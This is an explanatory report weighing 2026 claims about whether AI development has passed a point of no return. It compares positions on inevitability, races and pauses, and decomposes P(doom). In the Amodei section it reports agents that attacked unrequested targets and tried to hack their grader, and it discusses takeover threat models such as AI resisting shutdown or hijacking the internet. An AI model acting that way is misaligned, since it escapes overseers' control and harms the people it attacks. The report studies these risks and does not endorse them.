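# Has AI development already passed a point of no return? The competing claims and their evidence

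## What it means to say that the point of no return has passed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that the leading AI companies openly aim to build systems general enough to do anything a person can do. One of the main disputes about AI is now whether anyone can still stop these companies or slow them down.

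In late 2026, writers confidently disagree about whether AI development has passed a point of no return. The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, thinks that a sufficiently frightened world might slow AI development but that a complete halt is out of reach. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote in November that "this path is not inevitable", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, called for an outright ban, which makes sense only if a ban would still work.

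Some of this disagreement is real, but much of it comes from people answering different questions. Smith is writing about a total and lasting halt, while Wang is asking whether the industry has to stay on its default path, so both could be right.

### The technology in late 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Companies train it by using many chips to adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, repeatedly until its output improves. The processing power this takes is called compute, and engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less hardware. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, and then runs on a single cluster of only a few. This difference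 matters for any proposal to halt AI, because inspectors can find a hall of 100,000 chips much more easily than a handful in a back room.

Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, a weekly survey of AI news, listed the newest models as of 19 November: Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol from OpenAI, and Hydrogen and Neon from Google. He thought superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that they might not. On the same day, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts' view that superintelligence may come as soon as 2027. That week, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he believed he had found a proof of the 167-year-old Riemann Hypothesis while working with Claude. ETV Bharat reported the problem as solved, while Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the claim as unverified.

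Most of the alarm concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that this has begun. In a passage that appears in The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), he wrote that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Smith's essay in Noahpinion sets out evidence on both sides. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's internal progress and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but METR relied on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own capability index. The technologist Ramez Naam looked at OpenAI's data and concluded that AI can automate only short chunks of research and that progress has not yet visibly accelerated.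 AI certainly assists AI research, but it is still an open question whether AI can do all of that research without humans.

Pacing is the proposal to slow the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. A pause is a stronger measure that would halt the training of more capable frontier models, either temporarily or indefinitely.

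AGI and superintelligence are worth treating separately, since a policy might come too late for one and in time for the other. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* offers a workable marker for each: AGI is AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and superintelligence is AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. The essay gives a 25% chance that less than a year separates the two, a 50% chance of less than four years and a 75% chance of less than ten. These are one writer's guesses, but they suggest that a policy too late for AGI could still come years before superintelligence.

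### Too late for whom, and for what

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, gave the phrase its usual meaning in this debate. In *The date of AI Takeover*, he argued that people should plan around the point of no return rather than the day of the takeover itself. He defined the point of no return as the day when the people working to make AI safer can no longer reduce the danger by much, which might come years before any machine holds political power. He was writing for people choosing careers. Someone who spends six years on a doctorate to work on AI safety needs to know when that work will stop being useful.

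He gave three examples. In one, a company has a superhuman system safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals its makers intend), rivals will soon have their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. In another, weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow down. In the last, persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously, even though AI is not yet capable of much else. In each case, people have become unable to persuade one another or act together, although no AI has yet seized control.

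The definition has a gap in it, which a commenter exposed in the discussion under *The date of AI Takeover*. A ball with a mass of 1 kg is falling. When does it become too late to stop it from hitting the ground? The question has no answer until somebody says what is available to catch the ball. Suppose it is a net that breaks if the ball arrives with a momentum of more than *X* kg·m/s. (The commenter wrote of force, but momentum is what the sum requires.) The ball gains 9.8 m/s of speed every second, so after *t* seconds its momentum is 9.8*t*, and the net will fail once

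*t* > *X* / 9.8.

A net with a limit of 9.8 kg·m/s can stop the ball only during the first second of its fall, and a net twice as strong can stop it during the first two. The ball falls the same way in both cases, so the moment of no return also depends on the net, and nobody can work it out from the ball alone and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

Kokotajlo replied that he had always meant the point to be relative to a "we", a group with a certain amount of influence left to lose. The commenter still expected influence to decline gradually, with no identifiable date when the point was passed. On that view, people lost a little influence when OpenAI was founded, and a little in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not abandon his other work to focus on the problem. Kokotajlo answered that the loss should be measured from the present, so the point comes when most of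 the influence that remains now is gone. Another participant argued that if "could" covers anything physically possible, there is almost never a point of no return, because somebody could always type out the code of a safe superintelligence.

To be useful for policy, a claim that the point of no return has passed must name an outcome, the people who might prevent it and the actions they could realistically take. In this report, the point of no return is the moment after which none of those actions by those people can still prevent that outcome.

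With the blanks filled in, "it is too late" breaks up into claims that need quite different evidence. Take three of the commonest.

- **Too late for a voluntary pause.** The actors are the companies. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* describes their difficulty: each may prefer a more cautious industry, but none wants to be the only cautious firm in it. If that pressure is now too strong for any company to resist, voluntary restraint is finished. Nothing follows about legislation, which would bind all the domestic competitors at once.
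- **Too late for national law.** The actor is a single government, and the usual worry is that foreign rivals would simply carry on. How much that matters depends on how far the rivals rely on the country that slows down. Kokotajlo, in a discussion that Rodriguez and Cox present, holds that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so that American rules would slow both countries. If he is wrong about this, national law might fail while a treaty would still succeed.
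- **Too late for a treaty.** The actors are the major powers together, and they would have to be able to check on each other. For this to be too late, monitoring itself must have become hopeless. Barnett gives an example: algorithms so efficient that a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The failure of a weak measure is poor evidence that a strong one would fail. A company that breaks its promise to pause shows that such promises are weak safeguards.

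Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, frames the question as whether major governments could still impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further frontier development posed unacceptable risks. He lists fifteen pathways by which they could lose that capacity and rates each by how hard it would be to undo. He calls four reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and the refusal of states to accept inspection. He rates six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible, including continued algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. The ratings are his own judgement, but they show that an obstacle can be formidable today without being permanent. He also warns that it may be difficult or impossible to know when the point arrives, which makes it hard to be sure whether it has already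 passed.

### The hard form and the soft form

Alfour (2025), in *AI Timelines and Points of no return*, draws a different distinction, between a hard and a soft point of no return. The hard point comes when AI systems become capable enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. The soft point comes when people no longer want to turn them off, because the systems have become too entangled with the economy, the armed forces, geopolitics or even romantic relationships. Alfour considers the soft point underrated, about as irreversible as the hard one, and likely to come first.

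Technical and political claims that an AI system can't be shut down need different evidence. An engineer could in principle test whether a system can resist shutdown. Whether a society can bring itself to shut down something it depends on is a political question, and the answer can change. One reader of Alfour's essay gave the small example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew when GPT-5 came out and then restored for paying customers because the public liked it. This shows that public attachment to a model can affect a company's decisions, but it falls well short of showing that OpenAI, or a government, had lost the power to withdraw the model.

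Alfour has also described the soft form as the stage at which AI systems can in theory be turned off but too little geopolitical will remains to do it. A critic in the same discussion objected that will may be absent one year and present the next, in which case the point of no return has not passed. The critic suggested that will might return if China's leader concluded that superintelligence must be stopped, or if a collapse in employment brought opponents of AI into office. Alfour conceded that he had put the point badly and said he meant a condition in which "everything is so captive" that no independent will to govern is left.

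To say that the point of no return has passed is to claim that people have a lasting inability to reverse course, which is much harder to establish than a temporary unwillingness. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a similar "reversibility threshold", beyond which normal institutional processes can no longer rebuild the human skill and capacity that AI has displaced because the cost of rebuilding has grown too great. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control meets that definition.

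By that stricter test, governments' present reluctance to act proves little. Barnett sets that reluctance aside and asks what governments could do if they changed their minds. Someone could accept his whole analysis and still call the situation hopeless because they predict that governments will never change their minds.

### Three claims that people run together

Statements that it is too late usually amount to one of three claims, or to some mixture of them.

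The **inevitability claim** is that somebody will build AGI or superintelligence whatever anyone else does. The **unstoppable-race claim** is that nothing can make the competing companies and states stop or slow down, even if all of them would benefit. The **locked-in doom claim** is that catastrophe will follow whatever people do from now on.

They sound like three degrees of the same pessimism, but each could be true while the other two are false.

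Suppose that the United States and China agree to limit training and keep to the agreement. Progress slows, but research continues in small laboratories, and decades later somebody builds AGI anyway, by which time safety researchers have learned to control it. AGI was inevitable in this scenario, but the race did slow and no catastrophe came. Smith takes a somewhat similar position in Noahpinion, arguing that if a runaway burst of self-improvement is possible, it will happen, and that halving the pace of progress would only delay it, for example from 2032 to 2037 or from 2028 to 2030.

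An AI race that nobody can slow might still fail to produce AGI. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also summarises, find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They do not conclude that progress will stop. But if returns fell far enough, companies could reject every agreement to slow down, spend everything they had and still not reach AGI, and the harm would fall mainly on their shareholders.

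Locked-in doom could happen without AGI or a continuing race. In his introduction to the essay by Fist and Khan, Smith says he fears that someone will use AI to design viruses that kill most people on Earth. If copies of an existing model were already good enough for that, and no defence could be ready in time, the catastrophe would still be coming even if every AI company closed tomorrow. Smith sees a substantial chance of such a disaster within a decade or two and wants precautions against it, but he does not say that it is already locked in.

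MIRI holds that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe. That catastrophe is locked in only if it is also true that somebody will develop such AI this decade whatever anyone does. Barnett, who works at MIRI, does not accept this further premise. He writes that governments "currently have an opportunity to preserve their optionality if they act soon".

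## What people claim in 2025 and 2026, from inevitable to still preventable

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. Taken literally, this means the outcome is inevitable. But when Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. This suggests that Altman either changed his mind or only ever meant that superintelligence is coming at a speed people can still affect.

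### Inevitable AI and unstoppable races

Noah Smith argues the case at more length in a November Noahpinion essay, which also circulated as *Godlike AI Is Coming, Whether We Pace the Frontier or Not*. He relies on a 1993 passage by the novelist Vernor Vinge, who held that progress towards superhuman AI would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Each advance in automation, Vinge argued, brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got it first. If Vinge is right, neither a treaty nor a voluntary pause would work.

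Smith accepts Vinge's argument against a complete halt, but not against a slowdown. He also rules out a technical solution. If AI improves itself explosively, he expects alignment research to fall behind at once and the superintelligent system to determine its own alignment without us. Even without explosive self-improvement, he thinks steady progress at the present rate would make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

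Smith's argument is weakest where it moves from a strong incentive to the claim that a ban is impossible. He supports that step with Vinge's argument and his own conviction. Vinge assumed that somebody could always continue despite the law. For frontier AI, that depends on how easily they could get and hide the hardware, which Vinge could not have known in 1993.

Smith (2026) had already written in February, in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, that humanity's destiny is "(mostly) out of our hands". After his pet rabbit bit him, he observed that a tiger would have killed him. People generally keep animals they can restrain, but Smith expects humans will soon live alongside something more intelligent than themselves. He predicts that people will lose control, not necessarily that they will come to harm.

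Other writers base the claim that the race is unstoppable on how politicians behave. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes how governments responded to Amodei's September proposal. President Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins", while Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Alberto concluded that a slowdown "ain't happening". This was a reasonable forecast for that autumn, but it rests on what two leaders wanted in one month, and both could have chosen differently.

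### Dario Amodei, from January to November 2026

Amodei has published several long statements on whether anyone can slow AI down, and his answer has changed. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) dates the essay to 26 January 2026.

He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that AI almost emerges by itself from the right data and enough computation, and that its creation was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor. He argued that if one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast. If all the companies in democratic countries hold back, authoritarian states will keep going, and nobody has a meaningful way to make them stop.

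The remark about the transistor is an inevitability claim, and the rest is an unstoppable-race claim. In the same essay, Amodei rejected the locked-in doom claim, calling it "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and thought humanity's odds were good if it acted decisively and carefully.

He also allowed for what he called a "slight moderation". If democracies denied autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment, they could hold them back for a few years and use some of that lead to build AI more carefully. His complaint that nobody can enforce a stop is in some tension with a footnote in which he describes export controls on chips as simple and mostly effective. Controls that delay a rival for years are a form of enforcement, though a much weaker one than a halt would need.

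In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

The large change came on 12 September, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. His second was an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

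He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

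None of these steps halts training. Amodei also defended his opposition to the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter, which asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He thought nobody would have known what to do with the time. In his view, the models of that period were too weak to deceive or scheme in any serious way, so studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He believes researchers can learn far more from current models, and that an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

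Between January and September, Amodei changed his mind about slowing down but not about stopping. An extra year or two is a substantial delay for someone who had written in January that powerful AI might be only one or two years away. The change is consistent with his statement in January that stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger might justify much more significant action. By September he thought he had seen some such evidence.

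In January he mainly argued that no substantial slowdown could work because authoritarian rivals would be too hard to stop, and greater danger does not make them easier to stop. His answer now is to use up part of the American lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he still wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. By September he was treating competition from authoritarian states as a limit on how long a slowdown could last.

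In his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a delay to Anthropic's own training.

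The new element in Amodei's proposal was legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Under one version of the limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) quotes these passages and replies on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and seek a deal with China.

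Amodei calls a pause "infeasible" without saying who would be pausing. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads the objection about authoritarian states as being about a pause by the United States or by Anthropic alone. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. If China joined, the first of Amodei's three grounds would no longer apply. The other two would remain, but neither concerns feasibility. The November essay is therefore good evidence that Amodei opposes a pause, but weak evidence that the major powers could not carry one out together.

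### Locked-in doom

The best-known pessimists of 2025 and 2026 predict catastrophe if someone builds superintelligent AI, but they think it can still be prevented. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they want governments to prevent anyone from building it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and one of the most extreme pessimists, argues that people cannot control a superintelligence at all. He concludes that they should not build one, which assumes that catastrophe is still avoidable.

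*Quickly, There's No Time*, by Zvi, reports one of the shortest deadlines: Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Zvi considers it possible but unlikely that humanity will pass "the full point of no return" during 2027. He has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it were built that year, but he thinks companies or governments might still act together to slow or pause development. A few days later, at Thanksgiving, he wrote in *AI #196* that he was grateful that we do not "yet seem doomed".

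The locked-in doom claim has far fewer committed defenders than the tone of the debate suggests.

### People who say there is still time

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, said in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* in June 2026 that it is not too late to step back from the brink, but that the window is narrow and closing. He wants an international ban on superintelligence, which he defines as fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. Under his proposal, other AI development for defence, science and commerce would continue.

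In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti wrote in September that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". He argues that nobody has a technical solution in sight, so a later superintelligence would be no safer than an early one. His disagreement with Amodei depends on whether a year or two of extra research would bring enough progress in alignment to matter. But "nothing" is too strong even on Miotti's own premises, because if the window for a treaty is closing, a slowdown would give governments longer to negotiate one.

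He wants the United States to pair a domestic ban with bilateral agreements and measures to deter other countries from building superintelligence. As signs of momentum he cites a bill that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September, and an open letter of October 2025 whose signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, to Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. These show that the idea has supporters in both American parties, but they are much weaker evidence about whether China would sign an agreement.

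Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a British peer, reaches a similar conclusion but concedes more to the pessimists, accepting that companies acting alone can't stop the race. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he notes that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. Hunt sees no sign that companies can or will arrange this among themselves, so he concludes that governments have to. He thinks they can, since no country gains by losing control of its own military systems.

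Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, agrees with many of the people who call AGI inevitable that it is possible and probably near. But he has argued since 2023 that governments should block its development, chiefly by capping the compute that anyone may use to train or run a model. After world leaders discussed superintelligence at the United Nations, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required "practical solutions". The campaign group PauseAI likewise wants a treaty to pause the most powerful systems.

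On 22 November, Alexandr Wang of Meta announced that "superintelligence is arriving". *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes his complaint about "a particular form of lazy thinking within the AI industry", in which people assume superintelligence is inevitable and ask only how to build it safely. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or over a system 1,000 times more capable than they are. He wants the industry to leave its "default path" and refuse a "handover" of society to AI.

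Wang was vague about where else the path might lead. Will Fithian, a professor of statistics at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should intervene. Common Dreams quotes Fithian's own proposal, which is to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China to make the halt international. In a follow-up post on 23 November, according to ETV Bharat, Wang cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months and Mark Zuckerberg's call for all laboratories to devote the vast majority of their compute to serving customers rather than to recursive self-improvement. Zuckerberg's proposal would slow self-improvement if companies followed it, but Wang named no way to enforce it.

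His essay therefore counts against the inevitability claim mainly as testimony from someone who runs one of the laboratories, believes the technology is close, and says the people building it still have a choice. He has not shown that they can make that choice together.

Less prominent writers had been making the same complaint. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, argues that superintelligence is not inevitable and that the belief that it is causes much bad discussion. He thinks the belief comes naturally because machines do improve faster than people, as the novelist Samuel Butler observed in 1863. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What if we just didn't build AGI*, objects that some circles take the arrival of AGI for granted and debate only when it will come and whether anyone can align it. It calls not building AGI an obvious solution, though not an easy one.

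### Inevitability as a sales argument

Another group of critics thinks the companies and their most frightened opponents share a mistaken premise. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, argued in 2025 that companies use the promise of AGI to shut down debate about what AI costs and whom it serves. Daly makes a similar argument about Zuckerberg in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*. He contends that "confident inevitability" helps Zuckerberg win shareholders' patience for enormous bets, and he points to the metaverse, the virtual world Meta earlier promoted at great expense. In Daly's account, the company presents a possible future as imminent, treats sceptics as people who do not understand it, and changes its measure of success when customers fail to appear.

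Daly also objects to the choice Meta offers between superintelligence controlled by an elite and superintelligence that Meta distributes to everyone. Governments could instead require independent audits, make companies liable for the harm their products cause, enforce existing privacy law or make data centres pay their full costs. None of these measures depends on a view about when superintelligence will arrive.

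The metaverse is a good reason not to trust Meta's confidence about the future. It is much weaker evidence about whether superintelligence is coming, because a claim can be both profitable and true. Daly himself grants that AI is already useful in ways the metaverse never was. Wang's essay also complicates the argument, because Wang is a Meta executive telling the industry to stop calling superintelligence inevitable.

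Some critics go further and deny that superintelligence is coming. "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote in reply to the alarm over Wang's post, Common Dreams reports. She sees the danger in the people who control the technology and might use it for authoritarian ends. In July, Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* had answered Miotti at greater length. It treats runaway machines as a staple of science fiction with no basis in a realistic understanding of AI, and it suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" to see which is more plausible. For example, people could use AI to design a deadly virus, but also to develop vaccines quickly.

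The example makes a fair point about what might be lost under a broad ban. But it does not address the position of Miotti, who mainly fears systems that nobody controls and wants to leave most AI development alone. The essay still supports regulation, including independent experts who would monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems.

The claim that superintelligence is not coming has also become harder to defend. By late November Anthropic had used Claude to shorten its proof of the Riemann Hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi, who regards the problem as solved. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check each step. One extraordinary result in mathematics does not make a system better than people in nearly every field, and Wang himself lists practical know-how and experimentation among the remaining gaps. But anyone who claims that superintelligence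 is not coming must now explain why those gaps will stay open.

The critics' strongest point holds even if they are wrong about that. When executives describe their own decisions as facts of nature, they make it harder for others to ask who made those decisions and whether anyone could reverse them.

### The positions side by side

The table gives each speaker's position and the action that he or she considers still open.

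| Speaker | Date | Claim made | Action said to be still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | June 2025 and September 2026 | Humanity is "past the event horizon"; later, it needs to pace the frontier | Pacing, with independent evaluators |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Doom if anyone builds superintelligence | Preventing anyone from building it |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Inevitability and unstoppable race; rejects locked-in doom | "Slight moderation", with the help of chip controls |
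| Hunt | February 2026 | Companies will not stop by themselves | International moratorium |
| Miotti | June and September 2026 | Not too late, but the window is closing | International ban on superintelligence |
| Persuasion | July 2026 | Runaway superintelligence is not a realistic prospect | Testing and approval of powerful systems |
| Amodei | September 2026 | The race can and must slow down | Evaluators, then agreements between companies and between states |
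| Aguirre | September 2026 | Pacing is welcome, but the urgency demands more | Practical measures; he has long favoured caps on compute |
| Smith, in Noahpinion | November 2026 | Inevitability; a complete halt is out of reach | A slowdown, if people become frightened enough |
| Wang, quoted by Raj | November 2026 | Rejects inevitability | Leaving the "default path" |
| Fithian, quoted by Common Dreams | November 2026 | Rejects the unstoppable race | Immediate halt to frontier training and a deal with China |
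| Zvi | November 2026 | Point of no return in 2027 possible but unlikely | Pacing or a pause |
| Amodei | 30 November 2026 | Pausing is "infeasible and undesirable" | Legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement |

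## Why a high probability of catastrophe does not mean that catastrophe is locked in

Some of the people who think an AI catastrophe is most likely also campaign hardest to reduce the risk. These positions are consistent because P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, is an average over the different things people might do. That average can be high even if some of those actions would make catastrophe unlikely.

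### Splitting P(doom) into its parts

Suppose the action in question is stopping the development of superintelligence. Then

P(doom) = P(stop) × P(doom if stopped) + P(no stop) × P(doom if not stopped).

The formula averages the danger across the possible cases, weighting each by its probability. The claim that doom is locked in means that even the best available action leaves the probability of catastrophe near 1. It is therefore a claim about the lowest risk that people could still reach, which may be far below the average.

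Here are three imaginary observers.

| Observer | P(stop) | P(doom if stopped) | P(doom if not stopped) | P(doom) | Reduction from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Ben | any value | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Clara | any value | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

Anna's P(doom) is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.875. She expects a catastrophe because she expects nobody to stop, but she thinks a stop would reduce the risk from 0.95 to 0.2. If a campaign raised the chance of a stop by ten percentage points, her P(doom) would fall by 7.5 points.

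Ben is far more optimistic but has no reason to join the campaign, perhaps because he worries only about misuse of existing models, which a halt to new training would not prevent. Only Clara believes that catastrophe is locked in. Anna and Clara would give similar probabilities of catastrophe, although they disagree completely about whether stopping is worthwhile.

"Stop" needs a specific definition here, since a six-month pause and a lasting treaty would give different probabilities. The two conditional probabilities also have to describe what a stop would *cause*. Governments capable of stopping AI are probably more competent in general, and their citizens might survive partly for that reason. If Anna's 0.2 reflects this competence, then 0.75 overstates the effect of the stop itself.

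### Overall figures and conditional ones

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. In the same sentence he says that our actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and he wants a pause now. He does not give separate figures for the chance of a stop and the risk with and without one. His 50% could come from an even chance of a stop, with a 10% risk if it happens and a 90% risk if it does not, and many other combinations would give the same total. But he cannot mean that the risk is 50% whatever anyone does, because he says our actions will determine the outcome.

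Irving uses the number to express how many basic disputes about AI remain unresolved, and he does not claim it is precise. In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he says the companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, though he knows of no strong argument that they will.

CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the risk above 10% within the next decade. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that he considers the risk from present models low and fears superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. If nearly all the risk comes from superintelligence, and superintelligence might not arrive within the decade, then the risk if it does arrive must be higher than the overall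 figure. For example, if superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving in that time, an overall risk above 10% would mean a risk above 20% if it arrived.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%, within thirty years according to Joop's *Als AI één kans op vijf heeft om ons te vernietigen*, a Dutch opinion piece. Common Dreams reports that he has also warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act before it is too late. Both remarks are second-hand, and he may not have meant them to fit together, but they can both be true. Suppose the overall risk is 20%, his upper figure, and Congress has a one-in-five chance of acting in time. Even if acting removed the whole risk, the risk without it would be 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%. On these assumptions, humanity would still be more likely than not to survive if Congress missed Hinton's deadline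 and lost its last chance to improve the odds.

A point of no return and locked-in doom are therefore separate things. Passing the first fixes the odds, which may be good or bad.

Other statements are explicitly conditional. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently. In that case, he added, most people could die, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, makes a similar assumption but is much less worried. He cut his estimate of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, "even assuming no further progress" on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. The two men really do disagree, because both are discussing roughly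 the same case, in which alignment does not improve much. Comparing Dalrymple's 5–8% with Irving's 50% is less informative, since Irving's figure also covers the chance that people pause.

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, implies a P(doom if not stopped) of about 1 but no particular value for P(stop). A reader who fully accepted the title and gave a lasting ban a 60% chance would have a P(doom) of about 40%, plus whatever danger remained under the ban.

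Roman Yampolskiy's figure of 99.99% is harder to classify. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists it beside the overall figures, but Yampolskiy argues that people should not build superintelligence, which suggests that his figure is conditional on building it. If he means it as an overall figure, it leaves only a 0.01% chance of survival by any route. If a stop gave humanity a 50% chance of survival, the probability of a stop could then be no higher than 0.02%, or one in 5,000. So either the figure is conditional or Yampolskiy thinks a stop is almost impossible.

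The same Axios article gives about 20% for Elon Musk and 10–25% for Dario Amodei, whose figure covers any catastrophic outcome, not only extinction. It also quotes Hinton as saying that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess". We can use the arithmetic above to check whether a person's statements are consistent, but it doesn't make their guesses more accurate.

Low estimates can also depend on an unstated condition. The optimists in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) point out that most predicted disasters, such as the Y2K computer bug, never happened because people fixed the problems as they came up. A low estimate based on this reasoning already assumes a vigorous response, so it is not an argument against making one.

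### Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky probably came closest of any prominent writer to claiming that doom is locked in. In an April 2022 post written in the style of an April Fool's joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". He wrote that survival was unattainable and that doubling humanity's chances would only take them "from 0% to 0%".

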